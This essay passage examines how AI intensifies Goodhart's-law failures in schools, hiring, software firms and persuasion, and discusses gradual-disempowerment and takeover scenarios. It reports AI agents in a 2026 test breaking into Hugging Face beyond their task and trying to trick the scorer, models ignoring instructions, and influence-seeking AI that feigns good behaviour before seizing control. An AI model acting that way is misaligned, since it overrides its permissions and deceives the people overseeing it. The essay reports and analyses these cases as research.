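Pupils, job applicants and employees can use AI to score better on the measures by which others judge them. It is harder to tell whether this harms the goals behind those measures, because that takes separate evidence, such as an exam that pupils sit without AI. Researchers have such evidence for schools, but for hiring and software they have mostly shown that a measure has become less informative or has risen faster than results closer to the goal.

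### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

Marks on practice exercises normally give a teacher some idea of what pupils have learned. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this holds when pupils practise with AI. The randomised trial involved nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey and covered about 15 per cent of the mathematics curriculum in three year groups. One group practised with an ordinary chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4, another with a tutoring version instructed to give hints instead of answers, and a third without AI. All the pupils then took an exam on the same material without AI.

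The trial's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice exercises than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent worse in the exam. Pupils with the tutoring version did 127 per cent better in practice and about the same in the exam. The table applies these percentages to an invented score of 30 out of 100 for pupils without AI, in both practice and the exam.

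| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 30 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 44 | 25 |
| Tutoring version | 68 | About 30 |

The ordinary chatbot fits the strong version of Goodhart's law because practice scores rose while pupils learned less than they would have without AI, though they may still have learned something. The tutoring version did not reduce learning, but its practice scores were even more misleading because they more than doubled without any clear gain in the exam.

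A pupil who gets help with a hard problem may sincerely believe she now understands it, so the pupils need not have been gaming anything. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton she was worried that people who use AI tools "as a crutch" would not build fundamental skills.

The trial used one model, now several generations old, for a small part of the year's lessons. Newer models solve school problems more reliably, so they would probably raise practice scores further, but their effect on learning could differ. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work. FutureEd cautions that the paper has not yet passed peer review and does not settle how much harm this does.

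AI can also improve learning itself. In a 2025 study of Harvard physics students, Gregory Kestin and colleagues compared a purpose-built AI tutor with a class that used active teaching methods. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The tutor taught new material step by step, whereas the ordinary chatbot in Turkey could do students' exercises for them.

### Applications that anyone can write

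Employers have long treated a carefully written job application as a sign of a good candidate. As with fluent prose in scientific papers, this works partly because writing takes effort. Suppose a job is worth $200 to a programmer, and a tailored application raises her chance of getting it by 10 percentage points. The application is then worth $20 to her. If writing it takes $10 worth of an able programmer's time and $30 worth of a weaker one's, only the able one will write it, and the employer can tell them apart. But if a chatbot can write it for a few cents, both will send one and the employer learns nothing from it. This proxy is informative because of the same friction that limits gaming in other cases. The economist Michael Spence analysed such costly signals in 1973.

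Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this change on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for single tasks. They looked at coding jobs, for which applicants submit a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to measure how well each proposal fitted the job and estimated applicants' effort from the time spent on each application.

Before chatbots became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, a substantial advantage when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to pay more for tailoring, because applicants who tailored their proposals were more likely to complete the job successfully. After chatbots spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success. Among proposals written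 with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

These observations show only that the measure became less informative. To estimate the effect on the goal of hiring able people, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from data that predate chatbots, then simulated it without any written proposals. The simulation gave these changes:

| Outcome | Change without written proposals |
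|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' net benefit | −4% |
| Employers' net benefit | Less than +1% |

Able workers lose out because they tend to need somewhat higher pay, and without proposals applicants compete mainly on price. Ratings and other visible information about workers explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in their ability, so they cannot replace what employers learned from proposals. Employers get less able workers but also pay less, and on these estimates the two effects roughly cancel out.

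The simulation removes the signal completely and leaves out everything else that AI might change, such as how well the less able workers do the job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), another study of the same website, also found that cover letters had become less informative, but found no evidence of an effect on overall matching rates or wages. Both studies can be right, because employers could fill as many jobs at similar wages while choosing less suitable people. Cui and colleagues expect worse consequences in labour markets where employers have fewer other reliable signals, or where candidates can apply for as many jobs as they like.

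### Counting AI use at Amazon and Meta

Some companies measure how much their employees use AI. They count tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and treat a high count as a sign that an employee is using AI well. In Silicon Valley, raising this count is known as "tokenmaxxing".

A Meta employee built a leaderboard of AI token use called Claudeonomics. It covered the company's more than 85,000 staff and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Some employees kept AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard disappeared two days after the press reported on it, and Meta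 said the employee had chosen to take it down.

Amazon set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that staff were giving the company's AI agents trivial tasks to climb internal rankings of AI use. Roytburg (2026) adds in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon had told employees their token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several feared managers were watching anyway. Some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after being criticised by managers for not using AI enough.

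Amazon closed its leaderboard, Kirorank, that month. It officially announced that the leaderboard had achieved its aim of encouraging people to use AI. But a senior vice president told staff that it closed because employees had inflated their AI use, which had cost the company money, according to a second Financial Times report cited in heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Amazon now counts "normalised deployments", which are meant to show how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code.

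In October, an Amazon memo to software engineers called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity. The memo did not abandon such figures, because its author thought that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). He suggested that managers check whether the heaviest AI users' output had grown too. The correlation may be real, since engineers with a lot to do probably use more AI. But using more tokens won't necessarily help an engineer get more done, and the correlation will weaken if idle engineers start running agents for show.

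The gaming at Amazon is well attested because employees described it themselves, but nobody has published how common it was. The wasted tokens cost money, but neither company has released figures that would show whether its staff produced less useful work as a result. The rankings may have helped at first. Gil Luria, an analyst who criticised them, told Roytburg that most people will not try something new without an incentive.

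### More code, and what became of it

Another company chose a measure closer to useful work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

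AI probably caused much of this rise, but the developers chose when to start using it, so the size of its effect is uncertain. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they adopted AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46 per cent at the level of use reached in April 2026. Other methods put the average increase from adoption between about 14 and 42 per cent.

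Engineers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, so He and colleagues checked for signs of gaming.

- Output barely changed when the target was announced. It rose when each developer began to use AI, and kept rising for months afterwards.
- The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines.
- New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole.
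- Developers were active about one more day per month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

These checks make simple gaming unlikely, but they do not measure how useful the code was. For example, AI tools may write longer code for the same task, and some of the bug fixes may have repaired faults in new AI-written code.

The firm's measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same. The share that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. But because output doubled, these rates imply that unmerged pull requests rose from about 2 to almost 7 per developer per month.

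The merge rate had also become less informative, because people were checking less of the code. Humans reviewed 89 per cent of pull requests at the start of the study but 68 per cent at the end, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on the public code-hosting site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. They warn against treating the number of reviews as a measure of human oversight.

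Osmonbekov reports a similar problem at the e-commerce company Shopify, whose head complained of "slop grenades", meaning AI-generated emails and code that give colleagues more to check.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, so their study does not show that pursuing pull requests made the firm's software worse. The target may have brought real progress, but monthly spending on one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

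Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If the two percentages applied to the same developers, each release would involve a little over twice as much coding activity as before. People still have to decide what to build, test it and prepare it for users, and AI may speed up these steps less than it speeds up coding.

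A manager who judged progress by coding activity would therefore greatly overestimate it. This fits the weak version of Goodhart's law, since nothing in these figures suggests that the software got worse. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value too. People have limited time for new programs, so a larger supply may spread the same number of downloads across more programs. A program with a few hundred users can also be very useful.

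Controlled trials give clearer evidence that AI can help with the work itself. In several experiments, developers completed set tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI, although experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer in a trial from early 2025. In customer support, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained most. Agents could have achieved this by closing cases too early, but customers also became more polite and asked for a manager less often, which suggests that the service improved along with the measure.

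### Messages trained to win

Businesses and political campaigns can also train a model directly on whatever wins customers or votes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models had instructions to stay truthful as they wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for candidates and social media posts about news stories.

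In training, GPT-4o-mini stood in for real customers, voters and social media users by simulating 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages and, in a second method, also on the reasons the simulated people gave. They then used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content in new messages, and had people check GPT-4o's accuracy.

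The table gives the results of the second method. The middle column shows how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50 per cent.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
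| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False or misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model, for example, advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from the "at least 78" in the news report to 80. Both models' campaign messages also contained more populist rhetoric, and their posts contained more encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

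If the goal is an accurately informed audience, these five cases fit the strong version of Goodhart's law, but most of the changes were small. In their summary, El and Zou report that a 7.5 per cent boost in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, but that was a rise from only 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. For sales and elections, they also pair the gain from one training run with the harm from another. They set a 6.3 per cent increase in sales beside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 per cent in the run with that increase in sales.

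Deception can't explain most of the success in sales either. Llama's training added misleading claims to about 0.3 per cent of its pitches. Even if each of those claims had turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points it gained. The models must have become more persuasive mainly in other ways, and the extra falsehoods were a by-product. Llama's social media posts were an exception, because they won more often while becoming more accurate.

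El and Zou tested one of these results on people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over from simulated customers to real people, at least when they had no money at stake. El and Zou did not run a similar test with campaign messages or social media posts.

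## The argument that efficient AI would spread these failures across sectors

Most of the failures described so far stayed within one institution or field. At Wells Fargo, for example, people outside the bank could expose the unauthorised accounts. Some writers fear that AI could cause many such failures at once, including in the institutions that would have to correct them. None of them sets out the whole argument in one place, so the version below is reconstructed from several works.

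1. Major institutions steer by imperfect proxies, such as test scores, profit and votes.
2. AI raises the optimisation pressure on those proxies.
3. Friction now limits the damage, and AI removes much of it.
4. This happens in many sectors within a short time.
5. Repair depends on institutions that are themselves failing.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein sketched much of this in 2022, in the post that named the strong version of Goodhart's law. He expected AI to make people more efficient at almost every task within a very short time. They would then face many side effects at once, just as their ability to work together on solutions was breaking down. Neth considers proxy failure especially worrying in AI, partly because developers train AI systems under heavy optimisation pressure, which will probably increase as they use more computing power. Neth's other reason is that a system used worldwide can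 do far more harm than one person chasing the same proxy. The fullest accounts of how repair could fail come from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and from Jan Kulveit and colleagues.

### Christiano's scenario

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people achieve goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not, because it can search through far more strategies than people can. Somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, machine learning would do more to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime.

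In his scenario the proxies work at first. Companies raise their profits by giving consumers things of value, and police forces reduce complaints by making people safer. Later, companies profit mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing, and the police reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. For a while people notice such problems and improve the proxies. Eventually the system becomes too complex for human reasoning, and people have to rely on further trial and error to fix it, which is also guided by something easy to measure. Millions of systems pursuing simple goals then resist attempts at large reforms.

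There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and informed observers can reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' aims are worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

Christiano was describing what failure would look like if it happened, and he did not think it was the most likely outcome. In the comments on the post, he wrote that he expected people to get AI systems to do what their users intend, at least well enough to avoid catastrophe.

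### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that societies with such flawed measures still serve people fairly well because their institutions need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national output goes to workers as pay. To make a profit, companies therefore have to sell things that people want and can afford, and hire people to make them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. An official can apply a foolish rule with common sense, and a soldier can refuse an order.

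If AI systems took over this work, profits and tax revenue would depend less on how people fared. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which need their citizens less and can ignore them more easily. They also expect AI systems to follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do.

Using one institution to rescue another could make matters worse. Suppose a government taxed AI companies and paid the money to people who had lost their jobs. Those people would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes, so they would have less power to object if it treated them badly. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift away from what people want even if every AI system follows its instructions exactly.

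Goodhart's law covers only part of this argument. If companies came to earn more by supplying one another's AI systems than by supplying people, profit would stop reflecting what people want, even if nobody had gamed it. In John and colleagues' terms, that would be largely an open failure, because it would result from people losing their incomes rather than from companies pursuing profit harder.

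### Whether more pressure does harm

The cases from schools, hospitals, banks and universities leave little doubt that major institutions steer by imperfect proxies. It is less clear that more pressure on those proxies would be bad. In a simple model in *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a fixed share of any gain in the proxy is real improvement and the rest is waste from gaming:

real improvement = ρ²G

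waste = (1 − ρ²)G

Here G is the gain in the proxy and ρ² is the quality of the proxy. If ρ² is 0.8, a gain of 10 consists of 8 units of improvement and 2 of waste. If AI makes pursuing the proxy ten times as effective, there will be 80 units of improvement and 20 of waste. People would lose on balance only if a unit of waste did more than four times as much harm as a unit of improvement did good. Yet *Photons = Tokens* concludes that stronger optimisation does not help, which seems to conflict with its own formula.

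The model's weak point is its assumption of a fixed share. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the first steps of optimisation brought most of the benefit and later ones made the answers worse. Whether extra pressure from AI does harm therefore depends on how close an institution already is to the point where more optimisation makes results worse, and hardly any institution knows how close it is.

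More hopefully, capable AI systems may understand what people meant. Christiano wrote his scenario before chatbots could explain what a school test is for. A current model asked to raise a school's scores can point out that the education authority wants pupils to learn and suggest ways to teach them better. This makes the old stories about machines that follow foolish orders to the letter seem less plausible.

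But the person giving the instructions may not share the authority's aim. A head teacher whose job depends on test scores may want high scores, and a model that understands her perfectly will help her get them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites Wu (2025) on regulations that rely on a specific test, such as a car crash with a dummy. Companies without a strong internal commitment to the regulation's broader purpose overwhelmingly designed for the test. A model with better understanding would help such companies find designs that pass. A model also does not always act on what it understands, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol used strategies that its instructions had ruled out.

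AI may also make it cheaper to check whether a goal has been met. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) argues that science need not drift towards proxies, because the drift depends on the cost of verification, which AI could change. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a year and has $20,000 to check them. At $1,000 a check, it can examine 20 papers, and an author who invents data will probably get away with it. At $20 a check, it can examine them all. Such a fall in cost would do more to prevent fraud than any appeal to scientists' honesty.

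Verification that takes little effort works best where people can say exactly what counts as correct. The same work on peer review cites a 2026 study by Hao and colleagues, which found that AI made individual scientists more productive while their research clustered around established topics. A program that confirmed every result in the scientists' papers would not have shown that they were neglecting riskier questions. Easier verification could even worsen the problem by making verified results the new target.

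### Less friction on both sides

People often limit the harm from a bad measure by not taking it too seriously. In TechTarget's *Your AI isn't failing -- your metrics are*, the business writer Bill Schmarzo says that human teams use their judgement and ignore directives that make no sense, whereas AI pursues whatever objective it has. He imagines a call centre that tells an AI system to reduce average call length. Calls get shorter, but customers feel rushed and their problems remain half solved. His example illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it, and human staff can behave the same way, as they did at Wells Fargo and as the rushed interviewers did in Ridgway's employment agency.

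According to an old anecdote, the mathematician George Dantzig, who had invented a method for solving large optimisation problems, used a computer to plan his own diet in the early 1950s. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution called for 200 stock cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. The bad objective did no harm because Dantzig judged each answer before acting on it, a step that is lost when an AI agent orders the groceries itself.

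However, friction also slows honest work, and AI can make either honest work or gaming the proxy cheaper. The effect depends on which becomes cheaper relative to the other. The table gives invented costs for raising a proxy by one point.

| Situation | Cost by real improvement | Cost by gaming | Cheaper way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 12 | Real improvement |
| AI mainly helps with gaming | 8 | 2 | Gaming |
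| AI mainly helps with the work | 3 | 8 | Real improvement |

Written job proposals resemble the second row, since a chatbot could make them look carefully written with almost no effort from the applicant. The customer-support agents who resolved more problems with an AI assistant are closer to the third row. The claim that AI removes friction is therefore true but incomplete, because AI's effect has to be worked out separately for each proxy.

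Regulators can use AI as well. Jacob and Levitt had to develop a statistical method to find cheating teachers in Chicago, and a school district could now run such checks routinely. Unlike any single agent, a regulator also sees everyone's results and can look for patterns across them. But Christiano argues that policing works only while the police understand more than the systems they are watching. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, other AI systems will have to watch them, and those systems will also have learned from imperfect measures. This argument is strong for systems far beyond human understanding, but much weaker for a pupil with a chatbot, because a teacher can set an exam in a room without computers.

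A proxy that AI inflates may still be useful. Suppose three schools score 50, 60 and 70, and AI tutoring in exam technique adds 20 points to each. The scores now exaggerate what pupils know, but they still show which school is best. If AI instead brings every school up to 90, the scores no longer distinguish between them. Inflation does the most damage when it helps the weakest candidates most, as it did with the proposals on Freelancer.com.

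Organisations may also have selfish reasons to keep some friction. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a 2020 analysis by Athey and colleagues, in which workers stop gathering information once an AI system makes most decisions. An employer that values this information may do better to leave people in charge, even if the AI system predicts more accurately. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to override such caution, because companies that insist on close human oversight would lose ground to those that don't. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how soon the cost of lost judgement shows up in a company's accounts.

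### How quickly AI spreads

The argument holds only if the failures arrive close together, and the best reason to doubt this is that new technologies change institutions slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in 2025, describing AI as a "normal technology" comparable to electricity or the internet. *AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion, and describes a big gap between models and useful products. A review in Jotwell illustrates the stages with legal work. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. According to a course page from Aalborg University, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades and think existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

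Surveys of companies gave them some support. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported in November 2025 that the share answering yes, weighted by employment, had dropped by a percentage point to 11 per cent, with a sharp fall among the largest firms. Other surveys found higher levels, partly because they asked employees about their own use, but several also showed adoption levelling off.

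Even organisations that use AI may have changed little. *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) ("Does AI fail to raise productivity?"), from the Japanese technology site @IT, describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. Sixty-nine per cent of the firms used AI, and 75 per cent expected to within three years, but 89 per cent reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of 2,473 small businesses used AI, up from 77 per cent in 2025 and 56 per cent in 2024, but only 15 per cent had fully built it into their main operations. All of them had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are probably keener on new tools than most. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet according to Prospect it has hired 55 per cent more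 radiologists since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them.

These surveys do not measure what the argument requires. A proxy comes under pressure as soon as the people it rewards use AI, even if their institution has not adopted it. Pupils and job applicants started using AI without waiting for schools or employers to do so. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that 19 per cent of workers at American small businesses said employees had mostly driven the adoption of AI themselves, while 11 per cent credited guidance from the organisation. In mathematics, monthly submissions to arXiv doubled in a year without any university deciding to change how mathematicians work.

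*AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a slow change can still differ in kind from earlier ones, so gradual adoption does not prove that AI will resemble electricity. The logic is fair, but it doesn't support the claim that failures will come close together in time. On present evidence, that claim is plausible for proxies that people can raise by writing text or code, such as coursework, applications, papers and pull requests. It is much weaker for proxies that depend on physical work, such as hospital waiting times, because AI can't yet operate on patients, although it can help a hospital falsify its waiting list.

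### Repairing many failures at once

Failures are harder to repair when they happen together, because a society can reform only so many measures at once. Each reform needs researchers to find the fault, journalists to publicise it and officials with time to deal with it. Suppose, for illustration, that a country can repair two sectors a year. It could keep up with one failure a year, but if ten sectors failed at once, the last repairs would not be finished for five years.

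Now suppose that reformers also need working courts, newspapers or universities, so each broken sector reduces the number of repairs by 0.1 a year. The table shows how long it takes to clear ten failures.

| Repairs per year | New failures per year | Time to clear ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 5 years |
| 2 | 1 | 10 years |
| 2, less 0.1 for each broken sector | None | Between 7 and 8 years |
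| 2, less 0.1 for each broken sector | 1 | Never |

In the last row, ten broken sectors leave enough capacity for one repair a year, which only offsets that year's new failure. If the country starts with nine broken sectors, it clears the backlog after about 24 years, but if it starts with eleven, the backlog grows. Such a small difference at the start can decide the outcome only because the example assumes that broken sectors reduce the capacity for repair. Without that assumption, the country always recovers eventually.

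Past cases give reasons for optimism. Britain replaced its target for £M3, the World Bank ended *Doing Business*, and Amazon closed its ranking of AI use. Repair was sometimes slow, as at Wells Fargo, but in each case somebody outside the failing measure had the information and the power to act. For the argument to hold, AI would have to damage newspapers, courts and statistical offices at about the same time as the institutions they watch.

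Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios more broadly, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. He says that they contain only feedback that makes the risks worse, so in them society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. They also act on expectations, as bank customers do when they withdraw their money after hearing a rumour that the bank will fail. Widespread fear of AI could similarly provoke strikes, bans or political upheaval well before AI did the damage people feared.

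The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform but thinks they would mostly aim at the wrong things. Neither they nor Jedlička have shown whether resistance would succeed, and Jedlička warns that the social conflict could itself be among the most serious disruptions.

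AI might also speed up repair. In a comment on Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that people with reasonably well-behaved AI systems would immediately use them to build better ones and to undo harms such as manipulation on social media. If people had already lost the power to do this, he argued, they would go on to lose almost all control, so he thought a long period of slow decline was unlikely. In the example with no new failures and independent repair, AI that raised the repair rate from two sectors a year to five would fix all ten in two years. Shulman's argument depends on those who control the best AI systems wanting to undo the harms, and a company that profits from manipulation may not want to.

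### Acemoglu on distorted intelligence

In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, October 2026), the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu argues that AI companies create "distorted intelligence" by relentlessly training models on narrow measures such as user approval, task completion and test scores. He says the resulting models cheat, flatter, hide what they are doing and confidently give wrong answers. Recent misbehaviour by AI agents has led heads of AI companies to call for slower development, because they fear systems that are both very powerful and out of step with human aims, but Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that well-trained and well-monitored models will escape human control.

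His main example is from July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended task, but justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". Acemoglu compares AI to a supercar. He thinks it may simply have faulty steering and brakes, whereas most observers, he writes, imagine that it wants to take the wheel from its driver. In his comparison, the engine is impressive because companies can improve that part just by adding computing power.

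He suspects that each round of training on a new measure adds a skill but can disturb the model's behaviour elsewhere, rather like overfitting. He accepts that nobody can be sure, because the models are so opaque. The investigators' finding that the agents were trying to trick the test's scorer fits his account. But narrow measures and high capability can both be part of the explanation. The same training, which rewarded satisfying the scorer, might have led a weaker model to try just as hard, but that model would have failed to break in.

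Acemoglu's view makes the argument about many sectors easier to accept because it does not depend on superhuman machines. He draws a parallel with social media, where companies used far simpler algorithms to pursue growth and a few narrow metrics, and did a lot of harm. He proposes simpler measures and applications built for single fields, which might keep training for legal work from affecting how a model behaves elsewhere. But a law firm could still choose a bad measure for its legal AI, and thousands of narrow systems could each optimize a narrow proxy.

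### Slow failure and sudden takeover

Slow institutional failure has no culprit, unlike the best-known story of an AI catastrophe, in which one system surprises its makers and quickly seizes control. People could in principle prevent such a takeover by making that system safe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the unintended result of many agents' actions, with small disruptions weakening society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose work Jedlička summarises, similarly expects manipulation, security threats, surveillance and economic disruption to accumulate until society can no longer absorb the next shock.

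If AI made school marks useless and hiring more random, people would be worse off, but they could still introduce supervised exams and trial periods at work. A slow failure becomes catastrophic when people lose the means to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruellest governments in history relied on people, who therefore kept some influence over them, and that systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI systems did the farming, policing and administration, a government could survive without meeting those needs.

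Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking say in what the economy and the state do. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to obtain food, land or energy because companies run by AI can outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the milder outcome as an enormous loss, since humanity could no longer choose its own future. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might find it tolerable while the prosperity lasted, but nobody could guarantee that the prosperity would last.

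In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. At some point, he said, humans could no longer reverse the change, because almost all those acting in the world would be AI systems that did not want them to. This scenario goes beyond Goodhart's law because it assumes that AI systems have preferences about their own position and the power to defend it.

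The second half of *What failure looks like* explains where such systems might come from. An AI system that sought influence would do well in training, because good results are a way to gain influence. It would keep behaving well for as long as that helped it gain influence. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, some automated systems might fail and set off failures in others. Influence-seeking systems would then have nothing to gain by cooperating, and people might be unable to regain control. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems.

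When Shulman pressed him in the comments, Christiano agreed that machines would probably take control by force soon after the slow stage, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the slow stage because he thought it was the last period in which people could still affect the outcome.

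## Remedies and how well they work

Most institutions can still improve a measure, pursue it less aggressively, hide part of it or abandon it. Each remedy has drawbacks, and several become less effective as agents get better at raising their scores.

### Changing and combining proxies

The obvious remedy is to replace a proxy when it starts to fail. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how this could work in their model of a recommendation website. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the value people gain from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. The designers find the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity and optimise a proxy that covers both, while holding the other attributes constant. They then measure the sensitivities again and choose a new pair.

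Suppose the site starts with 3 units of revenue and 6 of diversity. Each uses resources in proportion to the square of its value, so a small increase takes twice as many resources at 6 as at 3. Moving resources from diversity to revenue therefore adds twice as much value as it removes. This advantage shrinks as revenue grows and disappears when the two are equal, so the designers stop there. They had no reason to stop under their original proxy, which left out diversity.

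Neth objects that the designers would have to measure every attribute and its effect on total value, since any attribute might enter the proxy. They would also have to hold constant things they may be unable to observe. If they could do all this, they would hardly need a proxy. He still accepts the broader lesson that changing a proxy in time can sometimes prevent failure.

How well revising a measure works depends on how often it is revised and how quickly agents find a way round each new version. Suppose a regulator revises its measure once a year. If agents take six months to find a way round it, the measure works for half the year. If AI helps them find one in a week, it works for about 2 per cent of the year.

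A regulator can also combine several measures. In the earlier example, where learning and luck had equal variances, a school's expected learning was half its score on one test. If the authority averages four tests with independent luck, expected learning rises to 0.8 of the average score. But averaging cannot remove an error that all four tests share. If none of them covers speaking, a school can drop its speaking lessons and gain on every test. Neth points out that even a set of proxies can omit things that matter if nobody can measure them.

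The way a regulator combines the scores also matters. An average lets a school make up for poor science with excellent mathematics, whereas a minimum in each subject does not. Neither method protects a subject that nobody tests.

### Stopping early

Developers of machine-learning models usually keep some data out of training and check the model's performance on it. When that performance starts to fall, they stop training, even if the training score is still rising. Sohl-Dickstein calls this the most effective tool against catastrophic overfitting. His suggestions for society include suspending trading when share prices become too volatile, and leaving little time between a call for research proposals and the deadline, so that applicants spend less effort polishing them.

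Neth considers a similar strategy he calls "chill optimization". A regulator pursues the best proxy it has, stops if things get worse, looks for a better proxy and starts again. The regulator needs to know only whether the goal is improving or declining, not by how much. The strategy may never reach the best outcome, and things may get worse from the first step, but it limits the loss.

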